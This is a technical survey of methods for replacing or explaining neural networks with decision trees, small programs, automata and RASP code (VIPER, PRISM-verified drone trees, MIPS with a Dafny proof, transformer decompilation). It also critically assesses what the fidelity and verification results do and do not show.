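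The same experiments cast doubt on VIPER's weighting. At equal size, trees from VIPER's loop and from plain DAgger scored about the same on Pong, contrary to the 2018 result. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their two-input tests or their way of limiting tree size may explain the difference. The argument from A and B still holds, but the weighting matters only when a tree is too small to get both right.

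### Trees for a team of drones

Agents that act together are harder to copy than a single agent, because each one's best action depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to this case. It collects data from states that all the trees reach together, and drops examples on which too few of the trees would predict the right action, since one agent's correct move is often useless if its partners err. Replacing one agent's network with a tree at most six tests deep preserved at least 75% of the original performance in most settings.

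The most detailed recent attempt to combine imitation with verification is *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, June 2026). It studies teams of simulated drones, five in the main experiment, that search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. At each of up to 200 steps, a drone moves or stays and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within range. The meanings of the messages emerged as the networks trained.

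Farooq and Iqbal fitted one tree per drone to 100,000 pairs of states and actions from 1,000 episodes. Unlike VIPER, they gave every disagreement equal weight. On 20,000 further pairs, the trees' actions matched the network's 97.9% of the time. These trees had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes each. Agreement was 91.2% at depth 10 and rose only to 98.3% at depth 20, where the trees had more than twice as many nodes as at depth 15.

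Much of this fidelity came from 50 features that the researchers designed because they expected them to matter, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbors in range. With only the 14 numbers that a drone observes, such as its position and velocity, fidelity was 78.2%, and the added features raised it by 19.7 percentage points. Fidelity also depended on the form of the messages. Two other kinds of network performed the task about as well but sent lists of continuous numbers as messages, and copies of them reached only 84.7% and 86.3% fidelity. Networks that exchange discrete symbols seem easier to turn into trees, so developers who plan to extract a copy could design the network to communicate that way.

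To verify the trees, the researchers translated them into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of an event over all the runs a model allows. They wrote 18 requirements in temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as ordinary logic with added operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One was that the probability of an eventual collision be at most 1%. The trees met 16 of the 18, including all five about safety. They failed the other two because they did not capture all three targets often enough and took on different roles in 68.8% of runs, below the required 75%.

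For six of the requirements, the study also reports how often the original networks met them in 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Event | Required | Trees, computed by PRISM | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
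| Team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The trees do worse on every line, by a small amount for safety and by about four percentage points for the harder parts of the task. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the trees and networks disagree, with 68% of disagreements in crowded areas, where communication matters most, and only 7% in states close to a collision. They report an overall success rate for the networks (73.8%) but not for the trees, so these gaps are the only measure of lost performance. Part of each gap may come from the PRISM model, which makes a tree's action slightly random to reflect how mixed the examples in each leaf were. Removing this randomness changed the results by less than half a point.

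The result described as "verified" is a good estimate of the collision risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk is below 1%. PRISM could not handle five drones at once, so the researchers used it to examine two at a time and added up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs. That sum is a sound upper limit if each pair's probability is right. But a drone's behavior also depends on its other neighbors, which the model represents by frequencies estimated from 1,000 sample episodes. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They claim that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but the error alone would exceed it. Even for five drones, ten such errors would raise the computed risk from 0.3% to 1.1%. Errors of that size are unlikely to coincide, and for seven drones the computed risk of 0.41%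 was close to the 0.38% found in simulation.

Farooq and Iqbal also wanted to draw conclusions about the networks, which they expect to keep in use. This requires an extra argument that would be unnecessary if the trees flew the drones. They prove that a network's risk exceeds its tree's by at most the rate at which the two disagree times the number of steps. With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, this bound is 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge this and rely on the simulations instead.

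### Programs in a small language

Programs can also be trained to imitate a network. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) extracted programs that drive a simulated racing car. A person first writes a *sketch*, a grammar that defines which programs are allowed. For the car, the sketch allows any number of if-then-else branches, each ending in a PID controller. These standard controllers compute their output from the gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the speed at which the reading changes. A search then finds the conditions, targets and coefficients.

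The search starts from a program that roughly imitates the network. It lists programs with similar structure, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on a stored set of situations. It then lets this program drive, adds some of the situations it encounters to the set, and repeats until the reward stops improving. Verma and colleagues report that searching directly for programs with high reward worked badly, because a small change to a program can change the reward erratically.

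One result controls acceleration. Rearranged for readability, it is:

target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the center line, otherwise 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)

Here rpm is the engine speed on the simulator's scale, and a gap is the target minus the rpm at that moment. If the rpm has been steady at 0.40 and the car is on the center line, the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.16. At the same rpm away from the line, it is 0. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. A reader can prove by hand that, for the same engine readings, the program always sets the acceleration 0.16 higher on the line than off it, because the two cases differ only in the target.

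The programs completed laps but did not perform as well as the networks. They did drive more smoothly, tolerate more sensor noise, and transfer better to tracks not used in training. Verma and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the sketch, which excludes jerky programs from the start. But they could write a good sketch only because engineers already knew that switching between PID controllers is a sensible way to drive a car.

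*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) used a simpler search of the same kind to produce short programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the network they imitate. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) argues that imitation is unnecessary for some programming languages. Its method trains a ReLU network in the ordinary way and rewrites it as a program, turning each unit into an if-then-else test of whether it is on or off. This gave short and effective programs on several control problems, but the number of on/off patterns grows so quickly with the number of units that the rewriting is practical only for very small networks.

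### Automata from queries

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called its hidden state. If an RNN has learned to accept some strings and reject others, a finite automaton may be able to do the same. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extract such automata with L∗, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

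L∗ learns from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. A *membership query* tests whether the teacher accepts a given string. An *equivalence query* tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the teacher on all strings. If it does not, the teacher must supply a string on which they differ. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, but *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that with both kinds of query, L∗ finds the smallest correct automaton in time that grows only moderately with its number of states.

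For example, L∗ can extract an automaton from an RNN trained to accept bit strings with an odd number of 1s. L∗ queries the network and finds that it rejects the empty string and accepts "1", so these two strings must lead to different states. After "11" the network behaves as it did at the start, and reading a 0 doesn't change its behavior. L∗ therefore proposes an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd".

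Membership queries are easy, since one only has to run the network. Equivalence queries are the difficulty, because there are infinitely many strings. Random strings would eventually reveal a difference, but this can take very long if the automaton is nearly right. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed automaton with a second, rough one, which they obtain by sorting the network's hidden states into groups. (For this step they look inside the network, so the method is not purely imitation.)

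At first, all hidden states are in one group. The procedure feeds strings to the network and the automaton in parallel, shortest first, and records which automaton state goes with which group. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, that string is the counterexample. In the parity example, a different kind of conflict comes first. The empty string takes the automaton to "even" and "1" takes it to "odd", but the network's hidden states for the two strings are in the same group. Either the automaton separates two states that should be the same, or the group is too coarse. To decide, the procedure looks for an ending that makes the automaton classify the two strings differently, adds it to both, and runs the network on the results. If the network's classifications differ from the automaton's, L∗ gets a counterexample. If they match, as they do here, the procedure splits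 the group in two and starts again. It accepts the automaton when no conflicts remain.

Earlier methods divided the range of each hidden number into intervals in advance. Even with two intervals each, 100 numbers give 2¹⁰⁰ groups, about 10³⁰. Splitting a group only when a real string requires it avoids this growth.

Accepting an automaton still doesn't prove that it agrees with the network. Suppose the RNN works correctly up to 20 1s but wrongly rejects every string with more. The procedure may find no conflict among short strings and accept the automaton with two states. The smallest automaton that matches this faulty network has 21 states, because it has to count the 1s. Weiss and colleagues found such faults in real RNNs that had classified every training and test string of some simple languages correctly. The extraction produced strings that several of these networks misclassify, which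 showed that they had not learned the intended rule. In other cases the automaton grew beyond 30,000 states, and the researchers stopped the process and used the last automaton L∗ had proposed.

### Blind spots

A copy trained on examples can only learn what the examples contain. VIPER's loop is one way to address this limitation, and Verma and colleagues add new situations to their data for the same reason. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) identifies their procedure as a form of DAgger. Farooq and Iqbal fitted their trees to a fixed dataset, so the trees' 97.9% fidelity may not hold in states that arise only from the trees' own errors.

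The loop relies on the network giving good answers wherever the tree ends up. But a network that always stayed on the road during its later training had few chances to learn how to return to it. Kohler and colleagues also found that the trees performed badly where training had failed to produce a competent network.

A small tree may also waste some of its few leaves on states it will never reach. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show this on a slippery 12-by-12 grid of ice with holes. The best unrestricted policy often takes a complicated route through the right side of the grid. VIPER's tree, limited to seven tests, used some of them to imitate that route but was too simple to follow it, and the agent fell into holes on the left. The tree scored 0.19 on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. Vos and Verwer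 then computed a tree of the same size directly from the rules of the environment, without a teacher, and it scored 0.68. Their trees matched or beat VIPER's in 11 of 13 small environments.

The direct method makes the network unnecessary in small, fully described environments, which is a serious challenge to re-implementation there. But the method requires the probability of every transition between states, and the largest environment in the comparison, tic-tac-toe, had only 2,424 states. After two hours of computing on tic-tac-toe, the direct method scored 0.43 and VIPER 0.80. For tasks too large to describe in full, a network that learns by practice is still the only available source of good answers.

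No method of collecting data reaches every state. The best reply from proponents of re-implementation is that a solver can find faults the data missed. The fault in the toy Pong tree went unnoticed in 50 games, but the solver found it by considering all starting positions. The engineer can correct such a fault by hand or add the counterexample to the data, as L∗ does, and check again. The solver finds only faults that violate the stated property under conditions that the model includes. Farooq and Iqbal, for instance, assume that drones start in random positions, and warn that their results do not cover drones that start in a cluster.

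Any search that only runs the network will miss some behavior. If a network misbehaves on exactly one 64-bit input, a billion random queries have about a 1 in 20 billion chance of finding it. This is a serious weakness if the network stays in use, since the copy looks harmless while the network is not. If the copy replaces the network, the omission can help, because the copy never learned the misbehavior. But imitation drops rare and valuable skills just as readily, and an engineer can't tell from the data which of the two has been lost.

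## Reading a small recurrent network's algorithm out of its weights

A copy that learns by imitation can only reflect behavior that appears in the data. Looking inside the network may get around this limit, because the weights determine what the network does on every input. The fullest demonstration is MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which Michaud and colleagues use to turn small networks into Python programs. MIPS trains an RNN on a task, works out which quantities its hidden state stores, and writes a program that updates the same quantities. The researchers also produced a machine-checked proof for one of these programs.

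The RNNs in MIPS consist of two functions. At step i, f combines the previous hidden state with the next input, and g turns the new hidden state into an output:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

Both functions are small ReLU networks. If the hidden state takes only a limited set of values, two finite tables describe f and g completely, and the RNN is a finite automaton. MIPS looks for these values, expresses them as bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

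### Finding the smallest network

MIPS first searches for the simplest RNN that can learn the task, since a smaller network should be easier to decode. It can vary the number of values in the hidden state and the width and depth of both f and g. These five sizes give about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks from simplest to most complex. For each combination it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting weights. It moves up the ranking in increasingly large jumps until one network answers a batch of 65,536 test examples perfectly, then searches back down for the simplest combination that still works.

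The sizes it finds often make sense. When the task was to output the number from k steps ago, the smallest network had k + 1 hidden numbers, enough to store the current number and the k before it. Of the 62 tasks in the study, 16 needed only one hidden number, and the most demanding needed 81.

### Changing coordinates

Even in the smallest network the weights look random, because many different weights produce the same behavior. Take an RNN with one hidden number that outputs the running total of its inputs:

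hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + 1.5xᵢ and yᵢ = hᵢ / 1.5.

If we measure the hidden number in different units, h′ = h / 1.5, the same network becomes

h′ᵢ = h′ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ and yᵢ = h′ᵢ.

The outputs are the same, but now it is easy to see that the network is adding. Nothing in training favors the second version. A network with several hidden numbers can be rewritten in far more ways, because any invertible matrix A can mix those numbers. If the update is linear, hᵢ = Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + b, then replacing h with Ah turns W into AWA⁻¹, V into AV and b into Ab, and a matching change in g keeps every output the same.

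MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a *normal form*. The main step converts W to Jordan normal form, a standard arrangement in which the hidden numbers interact as little as possible. If f is not linear, MIPS calculates W as though the ReLUs were absent. Further steps simplify how the input enters and remove unnecessary constants. Finally, MIPS rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number. Unlike the changes of coordinates, rounding can slightly alter the network's behavior.

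Michaud and colleagues show the effect of the normal form on a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers. Without it, the extracted program starts its five variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and one of its update rules is "new b = b − c − d − e + x + 480". With it, the first variable takes the new input, each later variable takes the previous value of the variable before it, and the output is the sum of all five.

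### From hidden states to whole numbers

MIPS next runs the network on training examples and records the hidden states. For tasks about whole numbers, these states often lie on a *lattice*, a grid of evenly spaced points that may be stretched, skewed or shifted. With one hidden number, MIPS only has to find the spacing and the offset. Suppose the recorded values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. They differ from the smallest value by 1.5, 4.5 and 6.0, and the largest number that divides all three differences is 1.5. With this spacing and an offset of 0.2, the values are

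1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2,

so they stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The examples never produced the value for 3, but the method doesn't need it.

The offset is a matter of convention, since an offset of 1.7 would fit equally well and give 0, 1, 3 and 4. This freedom explains some odd constants in the extracted programs. The program for the running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. The program is still easy to verify, because the variable always equals 884 minus the total so far.

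Noise in real hidden states can ruin the calculation. If one difference were 4.51 instead of 4.5, dividing it by 1.5 would leave a remainder of 0.01, and an exact method would return 0.01 as the spacing. MIPS therefore treats small remainders as zero. It tries many thresholds for "small" and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, where the length counts both the size of the whole numbers and the remaining error. With two hidden numbers, it uses areas instead of lengths. Any two differences between lattice points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of one grid cell's, so the greatest common divisor of these areas gives the cell's area.

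When the network stores bits, its hidden states gather in tight clusters, with 2ᵇ clusters for b bits. The clusters have no labels such as "0, 1" or "1, 1", so MIPS tries every labelling and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters have 24 labellings and eight have 40,320, but 16 have about 2 × 10¹³. MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits, which takes eight states, but not for the parity of the last four, which takes 16. The number of labellings may explain the failure, although the researchers do not say so.

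The last stage is *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a table of inputs and outputs. For bits, MIPS can always list the rows in which the result is 1 and join them with "or". If only the number of 1s matters, it also tries a condition on their sum and keeps the shorter formula. For whole numbers, it first tries a linear formula. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols made from variables, constants and ten operations, such as absolute value, multiplication and remainder. The formula |a| − c, for example, takes four symbols. A formula must be right on 100 data points. If no formula is, MIPS still outputs a program, but it gives wrong answers.

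### Binary addition from training to proof

The smallest network that learned to add binary numbers had two hidden numbers, four ReLU units in f and a linear g. Its roughly 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. MIPS read them as two bits, the latest output bit and the carry. (The hidden state has to contain the output bit because g receives nothing else.) Two stored bits and two input bits give a table of 16 rows, and the shortest formulas that fit it are

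s = a xor b xor c

c′ = 1 if a + b + c > 1, otherwise 0.

Here a and b are the next bits of the two numbers, c is the carry from the previous place, s is the output bit and c′ is the new carry. "Xor" gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. These formulas are the *ripple-carry adder*, the schoolbook method of addition in binary. The network had learned this method from examples alone.

To add 3 and 1, the program starts with a carry of 0 and reads each number's bits from the smallest place up. It reads 3 as 1, 1, 0 and 1 as 1, 0, 0, each followed by more zeros.

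| Place | a | b | Carry in | Output bit | Carry out | Output so far + carry | Inputs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The output is 0, 0, 1 followed by zeros, which is 4.

The last two columns agree in every row, which matches the loop invariant for binary addition. After k places, the output so far plus 2ᵏ times the carry equals the sum of the inputs so far. Adding another place preserves this equality because a + b + c = s + 2c′, so the method is correct for numbers of any length.

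To get a machine-checked proof, Michaud and colleagues translated the Python program by hand into Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications and invariants next to the code and an automatic prover checks them. Their specification requires the output to equal the result of Dafny's built-in addition. They also wrote an invariant about individual bits, which states that the carry into a place is 1 exactly when, at the previous place, both input bits were 1, or one of them was 1 and the output bit was 0. Dafny accepted the proof. The Python program has 11 lines, while the annotated Dafny version has more than 100. The researchers would like to automate this work.

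The Dafny proof covers only pairs of inputs with exactly 10 bits each, although Michaud and colleagues write that it covers any binary numbers, and Tegmark told his audience in 2023 that it covered "any numbers whatsoever". There are only about a million such pairs, so an ordinary computer could test them all. Addition with 10 bits also drops the final carry, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0, and the specification allows this. The loop-invariant argument does hold for inputs of every length, provided that the loop runs to the end of the input and the program writes down the last carry, but the Dafny code does not check that version.

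The example shows how reading the hidden states can go further than imitation. Random training examples produce all 16 rows of the table many times, and those rows determine the program's behavior on inputs of any length. The network could still behave differently from the program, because its hidden state might drift out of the clusters on very long inputs, or some rare sequence might lead to a fifth cluster that never appeared in the data.

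### Results on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. They wrote the tasks by hand, aiming for ones an RNN could learn, and removed those on which no RNN reached 100% accuracy. MIPS produced a program that was also 100% accurate for 32 of the tasks, and its success depended heavily on the kind of formula.

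| Formula | Solved | Examples solved | Examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 of 18 | Sum of the last five numbers; motion of a mass on a spring | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean | 10 of 15 | Binary addition; parity of all bits so far | Whether the last three bits alternate |
| Other whole-number formulas | 5 of 27 | Absolute difference; addition modulo 3 | Largest number so far; addition in base 3 |
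| Outside the method's intended range | 0 of 2 | None | Recognizing palindromes; reducing a row of grey pixels to black and white |

Because of how the researchers selected the tasks, the success rate covers only extraction from networks that had already learned perfectly. It doesn't estimate how often the whole process, including training, would work on a new problem. Some of the solved tasks are also very easy. Seven of the 17 linear ones only require returning the current number or an earlier one.

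The correct programs MIPS produced were not always simple. To output 1 when both input bits are 1, a program needs only "a and b". The network for this task stored two bits, so MIPS produced a program that also stores two bits and updates one of them with a six-clause formula.

The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, and it solved 30. Both systems solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The conditions were very different. GPT-4 Turbo received example lists in a prompt and had three attempts, while each RNN trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether a method that never uses human code could solve problems that a language model could not, and in early 2024 it could. They did not claim that MIPS was better at programming.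 Language models have since improved so much that the comparison is only of historical interest.

### Noisy tables and continuous quantities

Michaud and colleagues identify noise as one of two main causes of failure, because it can put wrong entries into the tables. For the task "absolute value of the current number minus absolute value of the previous one", the hidden states almost form a lattice, but MIPS assigns the wrong whole number to a few of them. A person could still guess the formula from the table, but MIPS does not find it because it only accepts formulas that fit every entry. The researchers think training on a smaller range of numbers would probably help, and they report that MIPS came close to succeeding on many of the tasks it failed.

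A more tolerant search would probably solve more of these tasks, but someone would have to decide which rows of a table to dismiss as errors. This is easy for subtraction because the right answers are known. If nobody can specify the skill, though, an engineer would struggle to tell noise from a rare exception that the network had learned for good reason.

The other cause is that RNNs can store continuous quantities. MIPS failed on all three majority tasks, in which the network must output the number that has appeared most often so far, because the networks did not use discrete states. Suppose a network stores the fraction of 1s among the bits it has read. This fraction is a multiple of 1/3 after three bits and a multiple of 1/4 after four. Over ten bits, the widest lattice spacing that fits every possible value is 1/2,520, and a little noise can hide a lattice that fine. A short program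 could store the same fraction as a decimal number, so a simple program may exist even when MIPS fails to extract one. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding such variables to MIPS. Proofs about the resulting programs would then have to account for rounding.

RNNs also use continuous storage in other tasks besides majority. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) cites RNNs that classify the direction of motion or the sentiment of a text by accumulating evidence along a line of stable hidden states, where every point is a possible value. It describes fully understanding RNN mechanisms as an open problem.

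Some tasks do push a network towards separate states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed an RNN with 100 hidden units while it learned parity from all strings of up to ten bits. The network first developed a separate hidden state for each string. Around the time its training error reached zero, these states began to merge until they formed a finite automaton, and the network then worked on strings of up to 10,000 bits. Their explanation is that nearby hidden states lead to similar outputs. If two strings need the same outputs whatever follows, and the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's hidden state closer reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every later output. The theory predicts merging only if there is enough training data and the initial weights are small, so a network may fail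 to form separate states even when a simple automaton could solve the task.

Other failures have less certain causes. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, although the formulas are equally short. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that RNNs trained on modular addition represent numbers through a few repeating cycles, like hours on a clock face, which may explain the failures. On a clock with five hours, the positions are the corners of a regular pentagon, and no lattice in the plane contains all five. It is unknown whether the MIPS networks work this way. Addition in bases 3 to 7 may have failed because the formulas are too long. In base 3, the usual formula for the output digit, (a + b + c) mod 3, takes seven symbols, and MIPS tries at most six.

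### What stands in the way of larger networks

All these difficulties grow with network size. A hidden state that stores 30 bits has over a billion possible values, too many to list in a table, let alone label in every possible way. Larger networks also have more room for noise and for mixtures of discrete and continuous storage. A search limited to six symbols would miss most of the formulas in a realistic program.

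MIPS also benefits from choosing which network to decode. It trains many networks for each task and keeps the smallest one that works. This would be hard to do at scale, because the developers of a large language model could not afford to train it repeatedly in search of a simpler version. The results therefore support the second premise for small networks trained specifically for algorithm extraction, on tasks with short exact rules. They are weak evidence about networks built for other purposes.

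*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a direct successor, keeps this advantage and extends the method to transformers. Zhang and colleagues explain that ordinary transformers are hard to decode because they store different features in overlapping directions, so they designed a "Discrete Transformer" that keeps every stored number separate. During training, its attention heads, which move information between positions, gradually settle on copying a single value from a single place. Small arithmetic units each combine two stored numbers. After training, an automatic test checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and symbolic regression finds a formula for each arithmetic unit. For the parity of the last two bits, x and p, the result simplifies to x + p − 2xp.

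The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Binary addition was one of the four exceptions. Its program was 99% accurate, which is high for a network, but a program that sometimes gives wrong answers cannot be proved correct. The method also handled five tasks with continuous values that MIPS cannot handle, such as a moving average and the height of a falling object, with typical errors below 0.01. The published results do not include the majority tasks, so it is unclear whether the method overcomes that failure.

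Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up some of a transformer's power. A task that requires carrying information along the whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence grows, whereas an RNN can repeat the same step indefinitely. The method also cannot decode a transformer already trained in the usual way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead translates transformers trained on single synthetic tasks into RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

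## Extracting programs from transformers

Current language models are transformers, so the second premise matters for them only if extraction works on transformers trained in the ordinary way. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested this on small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method rewrites the whole network as a program and then shortens the program as far as it can.

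### Attention and RASP

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, such as words, letters or numbers, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. First, *attention heads* move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the information at those positions. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the transformer computes a score for every possible next token.

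The weights come from *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Two positions that both score 0 get a weight of 0.5 each. If one scores 10 and the other 0, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005. A head can therefore average evenly over the whole text or pick out a single position.

RASP turns these operations into steps of a program. A *select* step computes a score for each pair of positions, an *aggregate* step averages a variable using the resulting weights, and an elementwise step applies a function at each position. Huang and colleagues designed a dialect that keeps softmax, which other dialects leave out, so it can reproduce what a trained transformer computes. Their dialect also has a *project* step, which converts a variable into scores for the next token. Every program starts with both the token at each position and the position's number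 as variables.

### From weights to an exact program

Readers usually can't interpret the individual numbers in a transformer's lists, so the translation has to express them through variables that readers can interpret. Before the first layer, each list is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the token and one that depends only on the position. A head computes its score for two positions by multiplying their lists, with a matrix of weights in between. Multiplying out the sums gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select step with its own table of numbers. For example, a reader can look up how strongly an "a" attends to an earlier "b" in the token-with-token table. The head's output is also a sum of parts with known origins, so the same expansion works in the next layer.

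*Layer normalization* prevents the parts of each list from being separated, because it divides the list by the spread of its numbers, which depends on the whole list. The method therefore multiplies by a fixed constant instead. Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement leaves the network's behavior unchanged, the program computes exactly the same function as the network.

The exact program is far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each head in the first layer adds a new version of both variables, for a total of ten. Splitting the MLP into a separate function for each variable doubles this to 20, and each further layer multiplies the number by ten. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads needs a select step for every pair of variables, four million in all. These steps take up 16 million of the 16,201,616 lines in the four-layer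 network's program, compared with 56 lines in total for a one-layer network. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

### Pruning and simplifying

To find which lines matter, the method puts a gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces whatever passed through the connection with a constant, so the connection carries no information about the input. Training adjusts all the gates together, with a penalty for changing the network's output and another for leaving gates open. The method never has to write out the millions of lines, because it starts by pruning connections between whole heads and MLPs. It then splits only the remaining connections into separate variables for further pruning.

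The method next tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with operations from a small library. For example, a table with high scores where two tokens are the same and zeros elsewhere becomes the condition "same token". If nothing in the library fits, the program keeps the learned table, simplified where possible, or the learned function.

At each stage, the researchers check fidelity on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every scored position. The researchers call a decompilation successful if pruning yields a program with at least 90% fidelity, and they select the shortest such program.

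### The most frequent character

In one task, the network reads a string of letters and a separator and must output the letter that occurred most often. The one-layer and the four-layer network both reduced to three lines. In plain notation they are:

share(t) = the fraction of tokens so far that are equal to t

score(t) = 10,000 × share(t) if t is a letter, otherwise 0

prediction = softmax(score)

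The first line is a single attention head that gives every position the same weight. For the string "banana", the input has eight tokens, including a start marker and a separator. The shares are 3/8 for a, 2/8 for n and 1/8 for b, so the scores are 3,750, 2,500 and 1,250. Softmax then puts almost all the probability on a.

This program is easy to verify. All the shares have the same denominator, so in exact arithmetic the letter with the highest count always has the highest score, whatever the length of the string, unless there is a tie. The one-layer source network was right on 98.4% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens. The program agreed with the network on 99% of the sampled inputs, and its own accuracy rounds to 100%, so it seems to avoid a few of the network's errors.

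Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks from different random starting weights. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten networks, but the extracted program was the same for all of them.

### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

Copying a list in which no number repeats takes two attention steps. The first records the previous token at each position. The second finds the earlier position whose recorded token equals the current token, and outputs the token at that position. For example, if the list is 7, 3, 9 and the output so far is 7, the only earlier position that follows a 7 holds the 3, so the program outputs 3. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, the *induction head*, in language models, but the method recovered it automatically.

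If a number occurred twice in the list, two positions would match and the program could not determine which one to continue from. Some networks in the study learned to copy longer lists in which single numbers repeat but pairs of adjacent numbers do not. Their programs match pairs instead of single numbers. When pairs could also repeat, no network learned to copy longer lists.

The table shows how well the final programs did on the eight algorithmic tasks for which a network could handle longer inputs. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two networks or for one network at two stages of training.

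| Task | Fidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent of two bits | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent letter | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Copy a list without repeats | 94% | 100% |
| Copy it in reverse | 95%, 98% | 97%, 99% |
| Copy a list in which no pair of neighbors repeats | 91%, 99% | 92%, 99% |
| More frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings | 80%, 97% | 77%, 97% |
| Count from one number to another | 92%, 86% | 92%, 86% |
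| Sort a list of numbers | 90% | 90% |

The final simplification pushed two of the 13 programs below 90% fidelity. The sorting program makes errors, so it can't be proved correct, but its method is still clear. It goes from each number to the smallest larger one in the list. A programmer who recognizes this can write a correct sorter from scratch, using the extracted program as a hint rather than as the re-implementation.

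A short program can also contain a lot that nobody has explained. The sorting program has five lines, but one uses a learned table of more than 22,500 entries for 150 different numbers, and another applies a learned MLP. Across all the published programs, library operations replaced only 34% of select steps, 30% of project steps and 19% of MLP functions.

The program for nested brackets shows what this means for a proof. The network reads a string of brackets nested at most four deep and must say which symbols may come next. Its program has four lines. It first computes what share of the tokens are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. There is exactly one start marker, so its share equals one token and can serve as a unit. Another opening bracket is allowed if

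share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers,

which means that fewer than four brackets are open. But a learned MLP makes this comparison, and the researchers inferred the inequality by inspecting its output on sample inputs. To prove the program correct, someone would have to verify the MLP itself. That is still neural network verification, though of a much smaller network with only a handful of inputs.

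More training can make the extracted program harder to read. One network learned to copy lists in which no pair of neighbors repeats. At an early stage, its program matched pairs using attention alone. After further training, the network was no more accurate, but its program used a variable with over 4,000 entries, one for every combination of three symbols. An earlier version of a network might therefore yield a more readable program.

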